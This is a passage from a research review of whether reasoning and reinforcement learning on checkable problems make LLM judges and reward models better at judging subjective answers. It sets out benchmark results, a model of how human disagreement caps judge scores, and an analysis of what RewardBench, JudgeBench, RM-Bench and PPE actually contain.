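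Better thinking may explain only part of Math-RLVR's improvement in conversation. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, a quarter of the starting model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3% after Math-RLVR. Any training that taught the model to finish its answers would have helped. Yin and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already a working assistant. Math-RLVR raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while Chat-RM raised it to 35.1. But Llama also learned little mathematics from Math-RLVR (its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8), so it had little to transfer.

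The size of the gap in conversation depends on which AI judge is used. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, Chat-RM's lead over Math-RLVR on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13. None of the models used a long thinking phase before answering, so the experiment does not measure what long reasoning adds.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested eleven models offering emotional support with thinking switched on and off. Thinking made no significant difference to how well the models held back from giving advice. GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale of this behavior, but an instruction to listen and not solve raised its score by 3.5 points, so it could evidently hold back when asked. A model that does badly on an open-ended task may therefore be able to do better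 but not do so by default.

Better writing need not bring better judging, either. In *S2J*, a model that earned rewards only for its own answers became a worse judge.

### Two judges with different starting points

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges with 7 billion parameters. One started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and the other as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from R1's output. Both then trained to choose the better of two answers, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

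*S2J* tested both judges and the models they started from on the PPE benchmark. Its Correctness part pairs right answers with wrong ones, and its Preference part uses votes from the Arena website. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.4 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.0 | 59.8 |
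| RM-R1 from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.7 | 53.5 |

The judge that started as a reasoning model is better at recognising correct answers and much worse at predicting votes. The two starting models were almost equal on votes, so the gap opened during judge training, when this judge lost about six points and the other gained about five. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence for the transfer account than it appears. The researchers tested at most 512 pairs from each subset, which implies a sampling error of about two points in each preference score, too small to explain a gap of almost 12 points.

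The two judges differ in other ways that could explain it.

- **The underlying model.** DeepSeek built its 7B reasoning model from a version of Qwen2.5 that specialises in mathematics. It built the 14B and 32B versions from the general Qwen2.5.
- **Lessons in judging.** Before practising, the judge from the ordinary model studied about 8,700 worked examples of good judging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote the quarter or so that reached the wrong verdict, mostly on hard chat questions. The other judge had no such lessons.
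- **The prompt.** The first judge had instructions to write weighted criteria for chat questions and to solve reasoning questions itself before comparing the answers. The second was simply told to evaluate both answers and give a verdict.

The worked examples probably helped with chat. In a separate test with a 32B model, reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat category from 95.8% to 92.5%. Adding better instructions did not restore it, but adding the worked examples raised it to 95.3%.

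The next table shows which part of the difference between the two judges remains in larger versions. It compares them on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors, and on the helpfulness pairs in RMB, a test based on everyday uses of chat models. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first for the judge from the ordinary model and then for the judge from the reasoning model.

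| Size | Mathematics (RM-Bench) | Helpfulness (RMB) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 67.0 / 83.9 | 74.0 / 65.8 |
| 14B | 75.4 / 90.5 | 77.6 / 76.5 |
| 32B | 80.2 / 91.8 | 79.1 / 78.2 |

The reasoning model's disadvantage on helpfulness fell from eight points to one, so the poor result at 7B probably has more to do with that particular model than with reasoning in general. But at every size, judges built from a reasoning model scored 12 to 17 points higher in mathematics and no higher in helpfulness. Both the transfer account and the solving account predict this.

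Both judges were trained on the same set of pairs, about two thirds of which involved mathematics, code or other reasoning. Training on a different mix might have led them to judge differently.

### Judges that practise on open-ended answers

Several teams have included open-ended answers in a judge's training. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judge in *J1* on 5,000 pairs of mathematics answers and 17,000 pairs of answers to real chat requests. In each mathematics pair, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For chat, a language model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, and that answer counted as the worse one. The chat labels are therefore based on a deliberately introduced flaw, not on a reader's taste.

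They trained two sizes of Llama this way. They also tested versions of the same models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, without any further training as judges. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| The same, trained on R1's reasoning | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| The same, trained as J1 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 65.9 |
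| The same, trained on R1's reasoning | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| The same, trained as J1 | 72.9 | 66.3 |

The small J1 judge improved about as much on votes as on correctness. The large J1 judge gained seven points on correctness but less than half a point on votes, although three quarters of its training pairs came from chat. EvalPlanner, an earlier 70B judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, gained 4.5 points on correctness and lost a fraction of a point on votes.

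Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 beats the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers, citing results from RewardBench's Chat Hard and Safety categories. But R1 did better on the Arena votes, scoring 68.0% to J1's 66.3%.

J1's largest gain was on Chat Hard, where the 8B judge rose from 46.1% to 80.3%. The usual flaw in Chat Hard is an answer that departs from the instruction, and J1's altered requests had given the judge thousands of examples of it. So the judge improved most on test items that resembled its training, as the transfer account predicts, but this does not show that it learned anything about taste.

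The models trained on R1's reasoning are harder for the account to explain. The 8B version was not trained as a judge, yet it gained three points on votes, on a test of about 10,000 pairs, where chance differences are small. But R1's output included both checkable problems and open-ended tasks such as writing. Arena users also ask about mathematics and code, so some of the gain may come from spotting wrong answers. The 70B version gained only 0.2 points.

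Huang, He and colleagues (2025) trained the judges in *Think-J* mainly on human preferences. They first used 707 difficult examples with explanations by R1, then one of two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 or HH-RLHF. They removed R1's long reasoning from the examples and kept only its closing explanation, because they suspected that one key factor decides most verdicts.

After training with HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.1% to 78.6% on Chat Hard but only from 77.8% to 80.4% in mathematics and code. This reverses the usual pattern and suggests that gains follow the training data. However, training on the 707 examples alone had already raised its Chat Hard score to 75.2%. With the same training, Llama 3 8B gained 19 points in mathematics and code and 33 on Chat Hard, so practice on human preferences can also improve judgment of checkable answers.

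*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a model that can write and run short programs while it judges answers. Its 26,000 training pairs cover mathematics, code, instruction-following, safety and general helpfulness. A correct verdict normally earns a reward of 1, but on safety and helpfulness questions it earns only 0.1 if the judge has run a program, so the judge learns to run programs in some subjects and avoid them in others. Xu and colleagues report that TIR-Judge beats other reasoning judges by up to 7.7% when comparing pairs of answers, but they tested it mainly on reasoning tasks, so this result provides little evidence about taste.

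### The same training with and without reasoning

Training can improve a judge without increasing how much it gains from reasoning, because the judge could learn what people like and apply it immediately. To measure what reasoning adds, researchers need to train two judges on the same pairs, one that reasons before answering and one that answers right away.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares reasoning judges, called RRMs, with quick judges, called DirectJudge. Both started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models and learned from the same data. Most of the data came from Skywork, a general collection of preferences that includes some mathematics and code, and GPT-4o supplied some of the other labels. The 32B judges, but not the 7B ones, also trained on an extra set of pairs with checkable answers, which made up an eighth of the 32B training mix.

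The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it. The first four columns are RewardBench categories. PandaLM is a set of human preferences that covers qualities such as clarity and formality.

| Size | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Mathematics and code | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.0 → 87.7 | 69.7 → 70.4 | 85.5 → 80.7 | 79.5 → 90.0 | 70.3 → 72.9 |
| 32B | 96.1 → 94.7 | 85.1 → 81.1 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 90.9 → 98.3 | 76.7 → 78.8 |

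In mathematics and code, reasoning removed 51% of the 7B judge's errors and 81% of the 32B judge's. On PandaLM it removed about 9% at both sizes. The 7B result is especially hard to explain with the transfer account, because that judge was trained mainly on general preferences and still improved most in mathematics and code. *S2J* also tested the 7B RRM on Arena votes, where it scored 58.8%, one point below the model it was trained from.

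Defenders of the account can reasonably reply that the starting models had already learned from 800,000 examples of R1's output, and that later training in judging may be too short to change their habits. The training did change them somewhat. Based on keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively", the 32B RRM rechecked its reasoning in 63% of responses, compared with 53% for its starting model, and broke the problem into parts half as often. The judge had learned to spend more of its reasoning on comparing and rechecking, but this brought only a small gain on human preferences. Part of the gain may also not show up in PandaLM's labels if its raters often disagree.

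Huang, He and colleagues also trained quick judges on the same human preferences as Think-J. With HH-RLHF, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B led by 18.5 points in mathematics and code and by 4.6 in Chat, but trailed by 4.1 on Chat Hard. Most of the lead in mathematics and code came from the quick judge getting 16 points worse there during training, so reasoning seems to have preserved an existing skill more than it added a new one. With HelpSteer2, the reasoning version's lead was again largest in mathematics and code, at 4.6 points. For Llama 3 8B trained on HH-RLHF, however, reasoning helped most on Chat Hard, by 21 points. The quick judges learned by imitation rather than by trial and reward, so some of these differences may come from the training method.

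The best support for the transfer account comes from a less prominent test in *RM-R1*, which compared two 32B judges trained on the same set of about 9,000 pairs. One learned only the correct verdicts, and the other also learned the worked examples by Claude and o3.

| Benchmark | Verdicts only | Verdicts and worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| RM-Bench | 74.8 | 76.3 |
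| RMB | 66.9 | 72.0 |

The largest gain came on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday situations, rather than on RM-Bench, which depends most on mathematics and code. The account predicts this sort of gain from practice at open-ended judging. The worked examples also gave the second judge much more information than the verdicts alone, so it may have learned from stronger models both what a good answer looks like and how to think about one.

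This may explain why the other judges gained so little. A judge rewarded for the right verdict learns that it chose well, but not which of its reasons were good. In mathematics that is often enough, because sound reasoning tends to lead to the right answer. On a matter of taste, a judge can pick the preferred poem for a bad reason and still be rewarded. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that weaker models trained only with rewards often fail to discover good criteria for chat.

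In one example, two judges compared answers to a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained only with rewards chose the longer list because it was relevant, comprehensive and clear. The judge also trained on worked examples gave the most weight to accuracy, rejected some of the listed symptoms and chose the other answer. One of the rejected symptoms, vision loss, is a known complication of the disease. The question concerns medical facts, so better criteria here meant paying more attention to something checkable.

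### What would refute the transfer account

The clearest evidence that training on checkable problems improves judgment of open-ended answers would be a judge that trained on nothing else and then improved on subjective items with reliable labels. If the labels were unreliable, a failure to improve could be due to the labels rather than the training. The test should also leave out pairs in which one answer contains a mistake, because a judge could improve on those just by spotting mistakes.

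*S2J* comes closest to running this test, and its result favours the account. Training on checkable problems alone did not improve the judge's accuracy on Arena votes. That accuracy rose above its starting level only when the training included human preferences. But the result comes from one 7B model, which was also rewarded for solving the problems itself, and single votes are noisy labels. The July 2025 version of *J1* includes no judge trained on the mathematics pairs alone, and the training comparisons in *RM-R1* vary the method but not the subjects.

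A better experiment would apply the design of Yin and colleagues to judges. Researchers would build three training sets of equal size, one of checkable pairs, one of open-ended pairs and one of both. Starting from the same model each time, they would train two judges on each set, one that reasons before answering and one that answers immediately. They could then test the judges on pairs of stories that have no factual errors and where most readers agree which story is better, similar to the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, a test of judges on creative writing.

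If reasoning helped a judge trained on checkable pairs to judge open-ended answers as much as it helped one trained on open-ended pairs, the transfer account would be wrong. If it helped neither, lack of practice would not be the problem, and the solving account would become more plausible. If it clearly helped only the judge trained on open-ended pairs, that would support the transfer account.

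## How far people agree, and how much that limits a judge's score

That experiment needs stories on which most readers agree, because disagreement lowers even a perfect judge's score. The agreement-ceiling account depends on the size of this effect. Simple algebra shows how much of a gain disagreement can hide, and several studies have measured how often people disagree.

### The highest score a judge can reach

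Suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular of two answers, and the label records the choice of one person picked at random. Two people picked at random agree if both prefer the popular answer, which has probability p², or both prefer the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². With p = 0.75, they agree 62.5% of the time.

A judge that always picks the popular answer matches the label with probability p, or 75% of the time. It does better than a second person would because it never picks the minority answer. So a judge can score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, although researchers often treat that rate as a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this with simulations. Two annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels.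 The model matched the annotators with an average F1 score of 0.67, while they matched each other with 0.58. The model lost this advantage when it lacked too much of the information that the annotators used.

In a real benchmark, people agree more on some pairs than on others. Let d = 2p − 1 be the popular answer's lead, which is 0.5 when people split 75 to 25. Two people agree on that pair with probability (1 + d²)/2, and the best judge scores (1 + d)/2. If two people agree on a share a of all pairs, the best judge's score is at least a and at most

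[1 + √(2a − 1)]/2

For a given rate of agreement between people, the ceiling on a judge's score is highest when people split in the same proportion on every pair. It is lowest when people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, because a judge then has no advantage over a second person. In MT-Bench, where two people agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties, the ceiling is between 81% and 89%.

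### How much of a gain survives

A judge that picks the popular answer with probability q can match the label in two ways. The judge and the labeller may both choose the popular answer, with probability qp, or both choose the other one, with probability (1 − q)(1 − p). Adding these gives

score = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

An improvement in q therefore raises the score by only 2p − 1 times as much.

| People who prefer the popular answer | Two people agree | Best judge's score | A true gain of 20 points shows as |
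|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 points |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 16 points |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 10 points |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Disagreement among people shrinks the gain in a judge's score from reasoning, but erases it only when people split evenly. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many pairs, so disagreement also makes the shortage of subjective items more serious.

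The formula assumes that reasoning helps equally on every pair. If reasoning mainly catches obvious mistakes that most people also notice, less of the gain will disappear than the formula predicts.

Collecting several labels for each pair raises the highest score a judge can reach. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the share of m randomly chosen people who prefer an answer is an unbiased estimate of the true share, p, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m. If p = 0.75, the majority prefers the popular answer 84% of the time among three people and 90% of the time among five. A true gain of 20 points would then show as 14 points with three labels or 16 with five, instead of 10 with one.

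### How often people agree

In MT-Bench, counting ties lowered agreement from 81% to 63%. More recent studies have also found that ties account for much of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time.

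Experts also disagree with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI on professional tasks, experts in each occupation agreed 71% of the time, after spending over an hour on the average comparison. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tests how AI agents handle private information. Across 1,350 pairs of agent responses, people agreed 78% of the time about which response they preferred.

*TASTE* (2026) asked panels of five people to compare AI-generated graphic designs, and on average 74% of a panel sided with its majority. That is only five points above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins, since a majority always has at least three of the five votes. The 74% figure implies that two panel members agreed with each other only 54–61% of the time.

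Some of this disagreement is random, since people also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when their original preference was strong (74%) than when it was slight (59%). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored the same neutral reply to a question about Kanye West 87 once and 54 another time. A judge can't predict changes like these, however long it reasons.

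Other disagreements are systematic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes these from random ones because a model can learn to predict them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of human preferences about answers to mostly real requests: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

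The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Other causes included formatting (20% and 32%), unclear requests (20% and 22%) and aesthetic taste in creative writing (14% and 22%).

Mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, because some annotators missed them or thought them less serious. A reasoning judge that finds a mistake the labeller overlooked may choose the better answer and be marked wrong, which would make reasoning look worse than it is.

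The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs people disagreed on most, so the maximum score a judge can reach is higher on it than on the full collection.

### Agreeing on the parts but not on the whole

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI judges to compare answers overall and on separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Seven people rated 21 pairs of answers on which AI judges had disagreed. These people agreed on which answer was better 57.6% of the time, but on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

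This is a very small sample, and the researchers selected the pairs by hand. But on 11,524 disputed pairs, 21 AI judges also agreed less often on overall verdicts (49.8%) than on attributes (84.3%). In one example, all 19 judges comparing two home-workout plans found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found plan A more insightful. Overall, eight judges preferred one plan and eleven preferred the other.

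Two readers of the goldfish poems could likewise agree about the rhymes and the joke and still prefer different poems. A judge that has no information about a reader cannot work out how much the rhymes or the joke matter to that reader by reasoning longer.

Reasoning may help more with other attributes. When two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. A judge can check correctness and accuracy, so part of what looks like a difference in taste is a disagreement about facts.

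Cao and colleagues also used labelled examples to learn how much weight each attribute should have in each dataset. They kept the judges' verdicts on the attributes and changed only the weights. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset, in which differences in style made the labels easy to predict, reduced the average gain to 4.0 points. The original judges were therefore below the ceiling. They missed predictable preferences in the labels because they weighed the attributes differently from the people or rules behind the labels, which longer reasoning would not necessarily correct.

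The instructions people receive also affect how much they agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests judges on questions about images. While building it, the researchers found that some annotators marked answers down for trivial or ambiguous points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. They rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. All three annotators then agreed 75% of the time about whether an answer was correct, up from 61%. The rate of non-disagreement about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%.

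If people split in the same proportion on every answer, the rise in unanimity from 61% to 75% would lift the ceiling on a judge's score from about 85% to 91%. But the new instructions raised agreement partly by telling people to look for objective errors, which makes the task more checkable. The results of a benchmark with high agreement may therefore depend less on taste, which it is supposed to measure.

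High agreement among people does not guarantee that a judge will score well. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded pairs if all three annotators gave different verdicts or most of them called a tie. The best judge scored only 69% on the remaining preference pairs, in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect.

### Have judges already reached the ceiling?

Several studies suggest that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges on MT-Bench matched human preferences in chat more than 80% of the time, close to the 81% agreement between two people. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts rating conversations about conflict resolution and project management had a kappa of 0.45–0.64, and an AI judge agreed with the experts about equally well. The judge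 in *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of redrawing scientific figures, matched 72.4% of people's definite choices, which was higher than the agreement between two people. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts.

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still score higher. With p = 0.75, such a judge matches 62.5% of the labels and picks the popular answer 75% of the time, as a randomly chosen person would. If it always picked the popular answer, its score would rise to the ceiling of 75%.

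Many comparisons also favour the judge by measuring its agreement with a group but people's agreement with other individuals. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images. A judge had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of the four but only 0.53–0.58 with each person, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge therefore agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with each other, a more modest result than the 0.73 suggests.

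The difference can be much larger. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.715 between a judge and the average of 16 experts, compared with 0.158 between pairs of experts. Averaging removes much of the experts' individual variation. If the experts' ratings were all about equally noisy, one expert's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still lower than the judge's but by a much smaller margin.

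*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in three software-engineering benchmarks. It compares the best judge from each original study with the median human rating, and each person with the median of the other people's ratings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What people rated | People with one another | One person with the rest | Best original judge |
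|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries in Java: coverage of the content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Notes on code changes: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Notes on code changes: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge looks better than people in the usual comparison but worse in the fairer one, although the difference for readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the original judges. Two systems that combine several AI verdicts matched people on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46.

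AI judges sometimes seemed to do much better than people on the items with the most disagreement. He and colleagues showed that this lead could come from how researchers select those items. If researchers pick items because certain people disagreed about them, those people will necessarily show low agreement on those items, and anyone else will look good by comparison. When He and colleagues put a person in the AI judge's place, that person had a similar lead.

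Even on code summaries that all three people scored the same, the newer judges reached an alpha of only 0.52–0.68 on how well the summaries covered the content. People may sometimes give the same score by luck, but disagreement among them can't explain much of this shortfall.

### Judges agree with one another more than with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares checkable and subjective qualities of the same answers. Three people and five AI judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The checkable quality was "task quality", which meant meeting requirements that a rater could verify. The study treats the other two qualities, acceptable language and freedom from hallucinations (invented claims), as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

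| Quality | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

On task quality, judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another, but they fall well short of that on the other two qualities. Human disagreement therefore can't be the only obstacle, because judges would then match or exceed human agreement on all three.

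The percentages understate how much the judges could improve. If each rating combines a shared opinion with individual noise, a judge's correlation with one person can be at most the square root of the correlation between two people. That maximum is about 0.69 for task quality and 0.60 for hallucinations and language. The judges reached about 61% of it on task quality, 40% on hallucinations and 35% on language.

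Averaging the judges' scores closed much of the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how well single judges, groups of judges and one person each correlated with the average of the other two people. Their figures imply that averaging five judges raised the correlation from 58% to 88% of the one person's on language, and from 66% to 94% on hallucinations. Much of a single judge's shortfall therefore comes from errors that other judges don't share. The comparison favours the group, since averaging several people would also reduce their errors. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would stay slightly below one person on both qualities, because the judges also share some opinions that people do not.

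The study compared only one checkable quality with two others, and hallucinations are a questionable example of a subjective quality. Whether an answer contains invented claims is a matter of fact, so judges may have done badly because they lacked the relevant knowledge. The study also didn't test the same judges with and without reasoning.

Agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Huang, Liu and colleagues report that five AI judges of emotional support agreed with one another at least as well as people do, and that the correlation between people levels off at about 0.45. But the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings of real conversations was only about 0.40, and 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

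The ceiling also depends on which people supply the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43–0.61 with three experts but only 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The two groups seem to have applied different standards, so a judge that improved by the experts' standard might show no gain when measured against the crowdworkers' labels.

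### How much of the gap disagreement can explain

A judge's score puts an upper limit on how much people could disagree. If a judge matches 73% of the labels, the ceiling on its score must be at least 73%, apart from chance. By the shrinkage formula, at least 46% of a true gain should then be visible in the score, provided that reasoning helps equally on all pairs.

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports that reasoning raised its 7B judge's accuracy by 10.5 points in mathematics and code but by only 2.6 points, to 72.9%, on PandaLM's human preferences. If the true gain had been 10.5 points on both, disagreement among people could have reduced the gain on PandaLM only to about 4.8 points, not 2.6. For the 32B judge, disagreement could have reduced a gain of 7.4 points to about 4.3, but the measured gain was 2.1.

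Disagreement could therefore explain at most about 70% of the difference between the two gains for the smaller judge and 60% for the larger one. It would explain less if the real ceiling were higher than the judges' scores. Sampling error makes these figures rough, but they suggest that reasoning helps less with human preferences even after accounting for disagreement.

A small experiment in *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points the same way. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between their average estimates and an older reward model's scores was 0.80 for questions with a single correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several good answers. On datasets that the model had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. Estimates of what most people prefer should contain less individual noise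 than single votes, yet the model's scores still matched them less closely on the more subjective questions.

Reasoning may even make models worse at predicting what people will prefer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models predicted the variation in annotators' labels on three tasks. The kind of reasoning that RLVR teaches made the predictions worse, while simple step-by-step prompts improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback. This fits the transfer account better than the agreement-ceiling account, because the type of training mattered.

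None of these studies tests the agreement-ceiling account's prediction that reasoning helps more when people agree more. Researchers could test it using the individual annotations that Zhang, Wang and colleagues released for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They would run a hybrid model on the annotated pairs with reasoning on and off, then compare the gains on unanimous and divided pairs. They would need to leave out pairs containing factual mistakes, because people may agree most on those and the solving account also predicts a large gain there.

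## What judge benchmarks contain and what they can hide

Few pairs in the benchmarks behind most results on judges are free of factual mistakes. According to the benchmark account, this scarcity hides a real gain from reasoning on subjective tasks. Whether it could do so depends on the contents of the five main benchmarks, which are RewardBench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

### Why builders prefer known answers

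Labels are easy to produce when the answers are known, because a program can mark a model's attempts and pair a right one with a wrong one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, built pairs this way from nine models, with 20 attempts per question from each. Collecting human preferences takes far more people. For example, the votes in PPE came from 6,120 visitors to the Arena website.

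Test questions with known answers also leave little room for disagreement about which response is better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older preference collections to 60–70%. They wanted pairs with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for preferring one answer, such as a bug or a false statement, so that a good reward model could score 100%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also chose right-or-wrong tests over preferences, which they considered subjective.

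Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench partly because hurried human raters tend to favour the more plausible-looking or longer answer on hard problems. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the answers are equal on both counts.

### What the five benchmarks contain

**RewardBench** has 2,985 pairs in its four main categories. Mathematics and code make up 48%, and each of those pairs contains a correct solution and a faulty one. Another 25% concern safety, where the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that only sounds harmful. Another 14% come from LLMBar, and in these the worse answer departs from the instruction. The remaining 395 pairs (13%) are ordinary chat answers, and most compare a stronger model with a weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo with the much smaller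 Alpaca 7B.

The original release also included about 17,000 human preferences from older collections. Lambert and colleagues gave them half the weight of any other category, partly because the data were noisy. Many later studies, including the one by Jayarao and colleagues, report only the four main categories.

**RewardBench 2** has 1,865 prompts, mostly real requests to chatbots. In five of its six categories, a judge must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The categories cover factual errors, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter u), off-topic answers, and questions with several right answers (such as naming a colour of the rainbow). Some prompts in the off-topic category, called Focus, ask for a piece of writing, but the three worse responses in that category answer a slightly altered request. A judge can therefore get full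 marks there without comparing two good pieces of writing.

Every pair in **JudgeBench** has one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 270. The scoring is unusually strict because the judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a mistake. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. Some of the gain from reasoning on JudgeBench may come from more consistent verdicts as well as more accurate ones.

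**RM-Bench**, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), has 1,327 prompts. Each has a good and a bad response, both written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The chat category began with 805 everyday prompts. Liu and colleagues removed 286 that did not involve factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?", and had a model insert false statements into answers to the rest. After human checks, 129 prompts remained. The category therefore tests whether a judge notices a falsehood, including when the false answer is longer or better formatted.

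*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes **PPE**, a benchmark that tests correctness and preference separately. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that programs marked right or wrong. The preference part has 16,038 Arena votes on answers by 20 popular models. About 16% of these votes concern mathematics prompts, so the preference part does not measure taste alone.

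| Benchmark | Items | Share with a right answer | Other labels | High scores so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 48% | Safety rules, departures from the instruction, stronger against weaker models | 93% overall; 98% in mathematics and code |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 49% | Safety rules, off-topic answers | 84% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs, plus 270 | 100% | None | 90–93% |
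| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | 67% | Safety rules | 70% overall (2024); 92% in mathematics |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts | 100% | None | 73% |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | None | Public votes | 69% (2024) |

The scores without a year date from 2025 or 2026, and newer judges may have passed them.

Only PPE Preference takes its labels directly from people's choices. In the other benchmarks, a good score on "chat" mostly means that the judge detected a mistake, an off-topic answer or an answer from a much weaker model. *RM-OPD* (2026) narrows the mix further by counting only the mathematics, code and safety items from RewardBench and RM-Bench, which excludes all the chat items.

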